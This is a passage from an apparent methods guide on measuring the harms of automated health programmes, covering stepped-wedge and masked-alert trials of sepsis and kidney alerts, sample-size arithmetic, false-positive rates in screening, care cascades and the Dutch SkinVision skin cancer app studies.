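Economists have also run experiments of this kind with cash transfers, school vouchers and loans. To adapt the design to automated outreach, an evaluator could have the software contact 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of patients at different clinics and record how long people wait when they phone of their own accord. Varying the share is useful because, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains, a trial that randomises areas only to "programme" or "no programme" can detect effects on others but cannot show how those effects vary with the share of people covered. A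 health service needs to know this if it plans to expand. The design still fails if effects cross the boundaries between areas, so clinics that share a scanner or a telephone line belong in one cluster.

### Rolling a programme out in steps

Managers often refuse to leave some clinics without a programme they believe in, but cannot launch it everywhere at once. A stepped-wedge trial suits this situation. All clusters (here, clinics) begin without the programme, then start it a few at a time, at regular intervals and in random order, until all have it. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that the design is more efficient than a conventional cluster trial because each cluster also serves as its own comparison.

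A drawback of stepped-wedge trials is that the programme group comes mostly from late in the trial and the comparison group mostly from early on. Any error in adjusting for the passage of time therefore leads to an error in the estimated effect. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* suggests that these trials may be better described as before-and-after studies with a randomised order of rollout.

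Harms that build up gradually cause a further problem. Suppose a programme adds one day to waits at a clinic in its first period, two days in its second and so on up to nine days in its ninth, for an average of five days. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, prove that a common version of the standard analysis, which assumes a constant effect, would give half a day. In other cases the estimate can have the wrong sign. The error comes from the last periods, when every cluster has the programme and none is left for comparison.

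Analysts can avoid the bias by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and averaging them, but this commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times as many participants. Fewer are needed if a few clusters don't receive the intervention until the trial is over. In a calculation for 24 clusters and five periods, Halkiewicz and Alexeev found that holding back four clusters cut the variance of the averaged estimate by about a third. Anyone evaluating slow harms such as staff fatigue should try to negotiate such a waiting list.

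Often the programme has already begun to spread in a non-random order, as when police districts adopt gunshot detectors one after another. Evaluators can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at places that have started with the change at places that have not. If waits rose from 10 days to 14 at clinics that started the programme, and from 9 to 11 at clinics that had not yet started, the estimated effect is 4 minus 2, or two days. The method removes fixed differences between clinics and changes that affect them all equally. It fails if waits at the early starters were already changing at a different rate, for instance because managers began with the clinics whose queues were growing fastest. Evaluators should therefore check that waits moved in parallel over a long period before launch, although this cannot prove that they would have continued to.

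A before-and-after comparison has no comparison group, so it counts every change as an effect of the programme. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, describes a hospital system for which the before-and-after estimate of mortality looked favourable. A difference-in-differences estimate for the same system was imprecise and compatible with no effect. The review also covers studies that compare patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. Those studies can show how an alert affects borderline patients, but not how it affects people who wait longer because of it, since both groups wait in the same queue.

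Research on alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows how much study design can matter. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. The studies tested different alerts in different hospitals, so study design may not explain all of the difference. But hospital managers who had read only the non-randomised studies would have had good reason to install an alert.

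### Masked alerts and the kidney injury trial

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports one of those randomised trials, with 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. When the software detected kidney injury, it randomly assigned the patient to a visible pop-up or to a masked alert, which the system computed and logged but did not show to staff. Masked alerts let investigators identify both groups by the same rule and start follow-up at the same moment for each. Without them, investigators would have had to find comparison patients another way, perhaps from doctors' diagnoses, and would probably have missed the milder cases.

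Overall, the alert made almost no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with a visible alert died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of patients with a masked alert. In both groups, 8.9% of patients died. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the visible group and 33 (8.6%) in the masked group, a risk ratio of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). By the formula for the excess fraction, about 27 of the 59 deaths (45%) would be extra.

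This may be a real harm, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Wilson and colleagues planned to analyse each hospital separately before the alert went live in the two hospitals concerned. But they thought of dividing the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the data, and the result rests on 765 patients. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the ratio to 1.58. They looked for a mechanism, such as extra intravenous fluid or fatigue from other alerts, and found none. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is stronger than the data allow.

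The finding also shows how a safety check can miss harm. An independent board reviewed the accumulating data four times but never broke the results down by hospital. In the pooled figures, slightly lower mortality elsewhere offset the deaths in the two smaller hospitals.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts might distract staff from more important care. Their trial was poorly suited to detecting this because the same doctors treated both groups, and a distracted doctor might neglect a patient with a masked alert just as easily. But in the two years before the trial, 8.6% of kidney injury patients in the non-teaching hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the masked group. So there is no sign that visible alerts harmed the patients whose alerts were masked, although this is only a before-and-after comparison.

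Later evidence still does not make a good case for these alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, but also with more dialysis and more consultations with kidney specialists. They were not associated with fewer deaths.

### The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts

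SCREEN combined masked alerts with a stepped-wedge rollout on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, starting in October 2019. The software raised an alert if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. All wards began with masked alerts. About every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, switched to visible alerts and received staff training and regular feedback. The investigators listed three safety outcomes in advance: days without antibiotics, new infections with resistant bacteria, and infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*), a gut bacterium that often infects people after antibiotic treatment.

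The analysis covered 60,055 patients. These figures come from a summary of the trial on Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care research. The adjusted figure for deaths is a relative risk, and the others are odds ratios, which are close to relative risks for events this rare.

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Masked alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
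| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Code blue call for a resuscitation team | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

The adjusted result suggests that alerts prevented about one death for every 206 patients, but almost the same share of patients died in each group. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported the adjusted figure without the raw percentages, so readers could not notice the discrepancy.

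Both results can be correct. Most patients with masked alerts came to hospital in 2019 or early 2020, while most with visible alerts came later, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of the visible group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the masked group. The invented figures below show how this difference in timing can hide a benefit. In the example, the alert cuts the death rate by 15% in each period, but two-thirds of the patients with visible alerts arrive in the more dangerous period.

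| Period | Deaths with masked alerts | Deaths with visible alerts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 480 of 20,000 (2.40%) | 204 of 10,000 (2.04%) | 0.85 |
| Late | 400 of 10,000 (4.00%) | 680 of 20,000 (3.40%) | 0.85 |
| Total | 880 of 30,000 (2.93%) | 884 of 30,000 (2.95%) | 1.00 |

In SCREEN, however, the benefit appears only after a statistical model adjusts for the pandemic, and nobody can check directly that it adjusted by the right amount. If it adjusted too much, the alerts may have saved no one. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues fixed the method before the trial ended, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*. They foresaw that COVID-19 wards would be over-represented in the visible group and planned to adjust for them, so they did not choose the adjustment to get a good result. Still, whether a ward took COVID-19 patients is a crude measure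 of how ill its patients were, and both the virus and its treatment changed during the trial.

The raw comparison mixes two very different periods, so Sensible Medicine goes too far in treating it as the more honest one and calling the benefit minuscule. The article also describes the raw gap of 0.1 percentage points as a reduction in deaths, but deaths were very slightly more common with visible alerts. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, which seems fair. A reduction in deaths is more likely than not, but the estimate of 15% is much less certain than its narrow interval implies.

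The estimates of harm need the same caution because they depend on the same model, although their direction is the same before and after adjustment. For code blue calls, the raw odds ratio of about 1.64 shrank to 1.24, so much of the original gap probably came from sicker patients, and a finer adjustment might remove more of it. The rise in kidney replacement therapy could partly reflect better survival, because patients must live long enough to start dialysis. The rise in *C. difficile* is easier to attribute to the alerts, since 80.8% of patients with a visible alert started new antibiotics on the ward, compared with 72.2% with a masked one.

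In that last comparison, the patients who triggered an alert may not have been alike in the two groups, since the software raised alerts for 14.6% of patients on wards with visible alerts and 17.6% on wards with masked ones. The main analysis avoids this problem by including every eligible ward patient, with or without an alert. It would also count the death of a patient who had no alert but whose nurse was busy with one in the next bed.

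The comparison between wards would miss some displaced care. Wards in one hospital typically share an intensive care unit and a rapid response team. If visible alerts drew the team away from wards with masked alerts, patients on those wards would have done worse, and the alerts would have looked better than they were. Rapid response calls did not rise significantly after adjustment, which makes a large diversion less likely. Randomising whole hospitals would have resolved the question, but the trial had only five.

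### How many people an evaluation needs

Even a design with no bias will miss a diffuse harm if it includes too few people. For two equal groups, the approximate number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the programme and p₂ is the risk with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power).

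In the worked example, the programme raised the risk of an emergency admission from 2.00% to 2.05%. The term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0201, or about 0.0397, and the squared difference is 0.0005², or 0.00000025. So

n = 7.84 × 0.0397 / 0.00000025 ≈ 1.24 million

The trial would need almost 2.5 million people in total, more than twice as many as the programme contacts. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the harm roughly quadruples the number of people required. Detecting a rise ten times as large, from 2.0% to 2.5%, would take only about 13,800 people per group.

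Randomising clinics or wards raises the number again. Patients of the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians measure the similarity by the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if patients in a cluster are no more alike than patients in general and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m people per cluster, the evaluator multiplies n by the design effect:

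design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 patients per clinic and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11 and the trial needs 13.7 million people per group. Recruiting more patients from the same clinics hardly helps, because a clinic of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent patients, here 100. The evaluator would therefore need more than 12,000 clinics in each group, however large the clinics were.

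SCREEN's planners estimated a much higher correlation, 0.22, from hospital records. They wanted to be able to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%, which by the basic formula requires about 9,500 patients per group, or 19,000 in all. At a correlation of 0.22, a ward provides less information than five independent patients, so a trial that simply divided the 45 wards into two groups would have had almost no chance of detecting that fall. The stepped-wedge design, which also compares each ward with itself, brought the requirement to 65,250 patients. That number was feasible for studying deaths, but far too small to detect a change of 0.05 percentage points.

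When an evaluator can't enroll enough people to measure a harm directly, they can measure an earlier step that leads to it. If delays cause the extra admissions, the evaluator can measure waiting times instead, because everyone has a waiting time but few people are admitted. Suppose waits vary with a standard deviation of 10 days. Detecting an average delay of one day then requires 2 × 7.84 × 10² / 1², or about 1,570 people per group before allowing for clustering. The evaluator would still need other evidence on how many admissions a one-day delay causes, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

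Concentrating on people at high risk can also help. In an earlier version of the example, all 500 extra admissions occurred among 50,000 patients with heart failure, whose risk rose from 2% to 3%. A trial restricted to them would need about 3,800 people per group. But the evaluator has to guess in advance which group is vulnerable, and a wrong guess could make a harmful programme look safe.

Investigators who use the same definitions can also pool their trials, as Lei and colleagues did with 17 trials of cancer screening. If pooling is not enough, they can report the largest harm consistent with their data. For example, if 2% of people in each group of 100,000 had an emergency admission, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.12 percentage points either side of zero. For a programme that contacts a million people, that result would be consistent with up to about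 1,200 extra admissions, more than twice the 500 in the worked example.

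## Counting false alarms and the care they set off

False positives are easier to measure than a small rise in hospital admissions because they are common, the programme logs everyone the software flags, and follow-up tests usually show which of those people had the condition. It is harder to decide what counts as one false alarm and to work out how much of the care that follows would have happened anyway.

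### From error rates to numbers of people

The number of mistakes depends partly on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the condition, using a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

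| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 450 divided by 5,425, or 8.3%, so about eleven out of twelve flagged people do not have the condition. The test errs for only 5% of healthy people, but there are 199 healthy people for every ill one. In general,

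positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of people screened who have the condition. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false positives to 995 and raise the predictive value to 31%. Screening a group in which 5% have the condition, with the original test, would raise it to 49%.

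Other common measures hide the problem. The test in the example gives the right answer for 95% of people, and 99.95% of those it does not flag are free of the condition. But a test that never flagged anyone would be right for 99.5% of people, so neither figure helps much in deciding whether the programme is worth running.

Designers sometimes try to prevent false alarms by requiring many suspicious signs at once. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how this can fail. In one example, a surveillance system checks 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 or more, and innocent people match five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag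 about 226 of them. If the city also contained ten offenders and the system caught them all, its predictive value would be about 4%.

### Ten rounds of screening

Most screening programmes test the same people repeatedly. If each round wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and the rounds are independent, the share with at least one false positive after ten rounds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real screening rounds are not independent, because whatever caused one false alarm may still be there at the next test. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes a mammogram harder to read year after year. Suppose half of the people screened have a 1% risk of a false positive each time and the other half have a 9% risk. The average is still 5%, but only 35% of people have a false positive within ten rounds. In the extreme case, the test flags the same people every time, and only 5% ever have a false positive. Both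 cases produce as many false positives as independent rounds would, 50,000 for every 100,000 healthy people over ten rounds, but fewer people receive them.

*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) measured the cumulative risk of false positives from mammography, using records of almost three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. It counted a recall for more tests as a false positive if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year and before her next screening. It compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image.

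| Ten years of screening | At least one false-positive recall | At least one false-positive biopsy recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, digital mammography | 56.3% | 11.7% |
| Every year, tomosynthesis | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Every two years, digital mammography | 38.1% | 6.7% |
| Every two years, tomosynthesis | 35.7% | 6.6% |

In the table, the interval between screenings matters much more than the technology. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, since the average woman in the data had only 3.3 mammograms. They also exclude each woman's first mammogram, when radiologists recall about a fifth of women, so someone just starting screening faces a higher risk than the table shows.

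The formula for independent rounds is fairly accurate on average. False-positive recalls followed 8.2% of annual digital mammograms, which implies a 57.5% chance of at least one over ten independent rounds, close to the modelled 56.3%. But an individual woman's risk can be far from the average. Among women in their forties who have tomosynthesis every year, the ten-year chance is 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones.

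A programme can also change its number of false alarms considerably by changing its rules for recall, whether people or AI software read the images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that American radiologists recall 10% to 12% of women per round, while organised European programmes generally recall about 3% to 7%.

### Patients, alerts and time windows

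A predictive value depends on its denominator, and even specialists mix denominators up. Wang and colleagues write that only about 0.5% of American women recalled after a mammogram turn out to have cancer. Ho and colleagues report that cancer is found in 4.4% of recalls, which is 0.53% of all screening mammograms. Wang and colleagues seem to have mistaken the share of all mammograms for the share of recalls, which makes a recall look about nine times less likely to find cancer than it is.

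Hospital alerts are more complicated because the software scores the same patient many times and the timing of an alert matters. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied a sepsis alert in two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The alert came from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and showed staff a pop-up once the score reached a threshold. The software issued alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters, where an encounter is one visit plus any hospital stay that followed.

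| What happened in the encounters with an alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis began within six hours after the alert | 550 | 7.7% |
| The patient had sepsis, but it began at some other time | 1,703 | 23.7% |
| No sepsis | 4,930 | 68.6% |

Counting sepsis at any time during the encounter gives a predictive value of 2,253 out of 7,183, or 31.4%. Counting only sepsis that began in the six hours after the alert gives 550 out of 7,183, or 7.7% (Ostermayer and colleagues print 7.6%). The difference is the 1,703 encounters in the middle row. The alert came after sepsis had begun in about 1,126 of these, and more than six hours before it began in the remaining 577.

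That breakdown relies on the paper's table, which the paper's text contradicts. The table gives 550 encounters in which the alert came within the six hours before sepsis, while the text gives 1,126. If the text is right, the six-hour predictive value would be 15.7%. The headline figure follows the table, but anyone quoting it should know about the discrepancy.

The 31% and 8% predictive values measure different things, so neither is the single correct figure. An alert about a patient who already has sepsis is not a false positive, so the count of patients flagged in error should include only the 4,930 encounters without sepsis. The 8% figure also counts late alerts as failures, which makes sense when judging whether the alert gives doctors useful warning. Even the 31% figure may overstate the software's accuracy, because Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors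 had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture, and the alert itself may have prompted some of those orders.

They also compared the alert with a random one and stressed that the two had similar specificity. This is a weak criticism, because any alert that rarely fires will have high specificity for a rare condition. The random alert's six-hour predictive value was only 0.4%.

Epic has since released a second version of the model, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. In each system, they set the threshold so that the software flagged 60% of patients who developed sepsis, then calculated its predictive value in several ways.

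| What counts as one flag | When sepsis must begin | Predictive value across the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| The first score above the threshold in an encounter | Any later time in the stay | 13% to 26% |
| Every score above the threshold | Any later time in the stay | 13% to 26% |
| Every score above the threshold | Within 12 hours | 3% to 5% |
| Every score above the threshold | Within 4 hours | 2% to 4% |

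Changing the unit from encounters to scores substantially lowered the predictive value in only one system, from 25% to 14%. Shortening the window had a much larger effect. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for the two days before sepsis begins, the software produces 192 high scores, and only the last 16 fall within four hours of sepsis. The other 176 count as false alarms under the four-hour rule, although the patient did develop sepsis.

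At the four-hour window, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, blocking further alerts for eight hours after each one cut the number of alerts substantially, but the predictive value stayed low.

The result also depends on how the condition is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three common definitions to 198,494 encounters and found that a model's predictive value and how much warning it gave both varied. The model did best under Sepsis-3, the definition used for both sets of Epic figures above.

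An evaluator measuring the burden on nurses should count every alert that staff see, including repeats, while one measuring how many patients had needless blood tests or antibiotics should count patients. In either case, readers need the raw numbers, the time window and the definition of the condition to compare systems.

### Tracing what follows a flag

A false positive that a doctor dismisses in ten seconds does the patient little harm. The harm depends mostly on the cascade of follow-up care, though much of that care may be useful. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* notes that cascades can also follow tests that are well worth doing. Measuring how much care a test sets off requires patient records.

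*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with insurance claims. The study used data from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, on 75,275 healthy patients who had a yearly check-up in 2014. At the check-up, some had a heart tracing (ECG), a urine test or a thyroid blood test, which guidelines advise against giving routinely to healthy people.

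The starting event was one of those tests, done within a week of the check-up. To select tests that were likely to be routine, Ganguli and colleagues excluded patients who had a related illness in the past year, a related symptom around the time of the visit, or one of the tests in the previous six months. They followed the remaining patients for 90 days, starting on the eighth day after the check-up.

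Two doctors on the team agreed on a list of services and new diagnoses that could plausibly follow from each test, such as a heart scan after an ECG. The researchers then subtracted the rate of the same services and diagnoses among patients who had not had the test, and adjusted for differences such as age, region and other illnesses.

| Test at the check-up | Events per 100 patients tested | Events per 100 patients not tested | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
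|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 27.4 | 21.8 | 6.1 (4.8 to 7.5) |
| Urine test | 29.8 | 21.2 | 5.4 (4.2 to 6.5) |
| Thyroid blood test | 9.0 | 8.8 | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) |

Without the subtraction, an evaluator would attribute all 27.4 events to the ECG, more than four times the adjusted figure. Of the patients who had the thyroid test, 6.4% went on to have at least one event on the list, but the group as a whole had no more events than patients who had not had the test. The adjusted figure is slightly below zero, perhaps because the test replaced some later care or because the groups still differed in some way. If the groups did differ, an error of about one event per 100 patients would not be enough to explain the results for the ECG and the urine test.

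Counting only linked services also matters. Spending on the listed services, apart from hospital stays, was about $10 higher per patient after an ECG. Total Medicare spending over the same 90 days was almost $1,000 higher. That difference is far too large for an ECG to cause, and it probably reflects a few expensive illnesses or differences between the groups. An evaluator who compared total spending would have overestimated the cost of the cascade about a hundredfold.

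The method has weaknesses. Doctors may have ordered an ECG because they suspected a problem they did not write down, and those patients would have had more care anyway. Claims also don't show test results, so the researchers could not separate patients with an abnormal ECG from the rest. Finally, 90 days is too short for some cascades. Radiologists who see a probably harmless finding on a mammogram often ask the woman to come back in six months, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 17% of women screened every year will have at least one such false-positive recommendation within ten years. A longer window would include those visits but also more unrelated care, which makes the comparison group more important.

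Wang and colleagues cite a study that made a similar comparison for breast MRI. For every 1,000 women screened, MRI was followed by about 50 more imaging tests, 173 more procedures, 130 more outpatient visits and three more hospital stays than mammography. Doctors mostly offer MRI to women at higher risk, so the scan may not have caused all of that extra care.

Evaluators of automated systems have an advantage over Ganguli and colleagues, because the system's log records the time of each flag. But comparing flagged patients with unflagged ones would be a mistake, because the software flags people who look ill. Masked alerts avoid this problem. If masking is impossible, evaluators can compare everyone who was offered the programme with everyone who was not, and count the same services in both groups.

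### The Dutch skin cancer app

SkinVision is a phone app that rates photographs of moles and other skin marks as having a low or high risk of cancer. In 2019, the Dutch health insurer CZ offered it free to 2.2 million adults. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) used the insurer's claims to study the following year. Only 0.9% of those invited completed an assessment. The researchers matched 18,960 of these users with 56,880 non-users of similar age, sex, social and economic status, area, history of skin cancer and number of other illnesses.

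Among users, 6.0% had claims for malignant or premalignant lesions, compared with 4.6% of non-users. (Premalignant lesions are abnormal patches that may turn into cancer.) The difference was larger for benign lesions, mostly ordinary moles, for which 5.9% of users and 1.7% of non-users had claims. Per 1,000 people, 14 more users than non-users had claims for malignant or premalignant lesions, and 42 more had claims for benign ones.

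Earlier studies had put the app's specificity at 70% to 78%, and most skin marks are harmless, so many false alarms were to be expected. In the claims study, 37% of users had at least one high-risk rating, even though dermatologists who checked the photographs withdrew about a third of those ratings. Only 9.1% of the users with a high-risk rating had a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion within the year. About 6% of their matched non-users had such a claim, so doctors would probably have found many of those lesions without the app.

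The claims also show some of the follow-up care. General practitioners performed 75 biopsies or excisions per 1,000 users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users, and average spending on skin care was €65 for users and €43 for non-users. Smak Gregoor and colleagues put the cost of finding one more malignant or premalignant lesion at €2,567, of which €1,843 was spent on benign lesions. These figures leave out ordinary visits to a general practitioner, which the insurer's data did not record separately, and any worry that a high-risk rating caused.

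The same research group then ran a randomised trial, SPOT, with another insurer, DSW. They invited about 226,000 customers in and around Rotterdam, and 19,009 agreed to take part. Three-fifths of them got free access to the app for a year, and the rest had usual care. The first results appear in *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, and MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* adds details from a 2026 conference talk by the lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee.

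| Outcome within a year | Claims study: users | Claims study: non-users | SPOT: offered the app | SPOT: not offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or premalignant lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Benign lesion | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €65 | €43 | €63 | €47 |

The 6.9% and 6.3% probably cover both malignant and premalignant lesions. MDedge describes them as premalignant lesions alone, but they average out to the 6.7% that its article gives for both types together. The cancer figures are not fully comparable across the studies, because SPOT used laboratory-confirmed diagnoses and the earlier study used claims.

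The trial found no significant increase in cancers diagnosed. The difference was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.85), which is compatible with no benefit and with eight or nine extra cancers found per 1,000 people. MDedge's statement that people with the app were "no more likely" to be diagnosed is therefore a bit too strong. The increase in benign lesions was clear, at 1.3 points (0.7 to 1.7). By the formula for the excess fraction, about a third of the people with benign claims in the app group would not have had one without the offer. For the claims study, the same formula gives 71%.

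The result for benign lesions was the opposite of what the investigators had expected. In the Dutch trial register, Onderzoek met mensen, they had predicted more cancer diagnoses but fewer claims for benign lesions, presumably because a low-risk rating would reassure people. They had made these claims part of the primary outcome, so they could not easily overlook the result.

### Why the two studies disagree

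Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. People may download a skin cancer app because a mole has changed or because they have always worried about their skin, and they might well have seen a doctor anyway. Matching on age, sex and medical history does not correct for this, because insurance records do not show who has just noticed a strange mole.

In the claims study, 3.5% of users whose ratings were all low-risk had claims for benign lesions, against 1.7% of their matched non-users. These users account for about 27% of the extra benign claims, and a false alarm from the app cannot have sent them to the doctor. Smak Gregoor and colleagues take the result as a sign that app users included people who were generally more worried about their skin. The app may also have made some of them more attentive to their skin.

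Smak Gregoor and colleagues also checked for self-selection with a negative control: they compared users' and non-users' claims for skin conditions that the app should not affect, such as varicose veins. If users have more of these claims, the groups probably differ in how readily they see a dermatologist. Overall, the difference was small (5.3% against 4.9%) and not statistically significant. But users with a high-risk rating had clearly more unrelated claims than their matched non-users, and users with a history of skin cancer or premalignant lesions had fewer, so the matching worked less well in those subgroups than in the whole sample. Even identical rates in every group would not have ruled out self-selection, since a person worried about one mole has no special reason to see a doctor about varicose veins.

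Randomisation removed this bias from SPOT but did not make the participants typical. They were 2.8 times as likely as people who ignored the invitation to have a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion (6.7% against 2.4%). The control group had also joined a study about skin cancer, and the researchers had told them to see their general practitioner about any lesion that worried them. Wakkee suggests this may have prompted them to get suspicious marks checked, which would make the app look less useful for finding cancer. It could also have hidden some of the harm, since 2.6% of the control group had benign claims, compared with 1.7% of non-users in the earlier study.

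The studies also covered different groups. The claims study included only people who had completed an assessment, while SPOT included everyone offered the app, whether or not they used it. If only half used it, an average increase of 1.3 points would mean an increase of 2.6 points among users. So self-selection may not explain the whole gap between 4.2 and 1.3 points.

An evaluator could have avoided self-selection without a trial by comparing everyone CZ invited with similar people it did not invite. But only 0.9% of those invited used the app, so an increase of 4.2 points among users becomes less than 0.04 points among everyone invited. By the formula for sample size, detecting a difference that small would take about 1.8 million people in each group.

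For an insurer deciding whether to offer the app, SPOT is the better guide, at least for customers interested enough to join a study. It is good evidence that offering the app increases the number of people who receive care for benign lesions, by about 13 per 1,000 people offered it. The claims study probably overstates the app's effects on its users, but it shows the same pattern under ordinary conditions. SPOT concludes that offering the app nationwide is not the best strategy at its current accuracy and that people at higher risk may be a better target, which makes sense because a larger share of alarms are correct in groups where skin cancer is more common. SkinVision helped to fund the trial, but the investigators designed it, and the main finding does not favor the company.

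Wakkee cautions that the trial recorded few cancers and that a year is a short time. A low-risk rating might still spare some people a visit. In a pilot study of 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner about a skin lesion, half said they would stay home if the app rated it low-risk. The group is now checking what people actually do. SPOT participants will have two more years of follow-up, but the control group also got the app for the second year, so the later data can only show how earlier access compares with later access, not what would have happened without the app.

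## Estimating how many people were diagnosed needlessly

Evaluators cannot count overdiagnosed people one by one, as they can with false positives, so they usually start from excess incidence, the number of diagnoses in a screened group beyond those expected without screening. In the first years of a programme, this number greatly exaggerates overdiagnosis because it also includes people whose cancers would have been diagnosed later without screening.

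### Early diagnoses and extra diagnoses

Lead time is how much sooner screening leads to a diagnosis than symptoms would have. If a mammogram finds a tumour in 2026 that would have caused a noticeable lump in 2029, the lead time is three years. For those three years, the woman is an extra case in the screened group. She stops being an extra case in 2029, when a similar woman in the unscreened group finds her own lump, whereas an overdiagnosed woman remains one permanently.

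Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, describe overdiagnosed people as those whose lead time is longer than the rest of their lives. To show how large the temporary excess of diagnoses can be, they modelled an imaginary population similar to the women aged 50 to 79 in England and Wales in the late 1980s. Those aged 50 to 69 had a mammogram every two years for 20 years, and then screening stopped. The model had an average lead time of 40 months and no overdiagnosis, yet screening raised the number of diagnoses among women in their fifties from 4,540 to 20,756 in the first year.

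| Years since screening began | Excess diagnoses at ages 50 to 69 | Excess diagnoses at ages 50 to 79 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102% | 62% |
| 10 | 51% | 25% |
| 20 | 37% | 14% |
| 25 | 20% | 3% |
| 30 | 15% | 1% |

The two columns differ because screening finds some cancers in women's sixties that would otherwise have caused symptoms in their seventies. Women who have left the programme therefore have fewer diagnoses than unscreened women of the same age, a difference researchers call the compensatory drop. Lead time explains the whole excess if this drop is as large as the earlier rise. If the drop is smaller and the groups are otherwise alike, the remaining excess is overdiagnosis.

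The drop takes a long time to appear in full. In the model's first ten years, 70% of the cancers among women in their seventies were in women who had never had a screening mammogram, mostly because they were already too old when the programme began. Duffy and Parmar use this to reinterpret a Norwegian study that found an excess of 18% after about ten years, even with older women included. Their model gives an excess of 25% at that point if every woman attends and 19% at Norway's attendance of 77%, so lead time alone could account for the Norwegian result.

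### Trials in which screening stops

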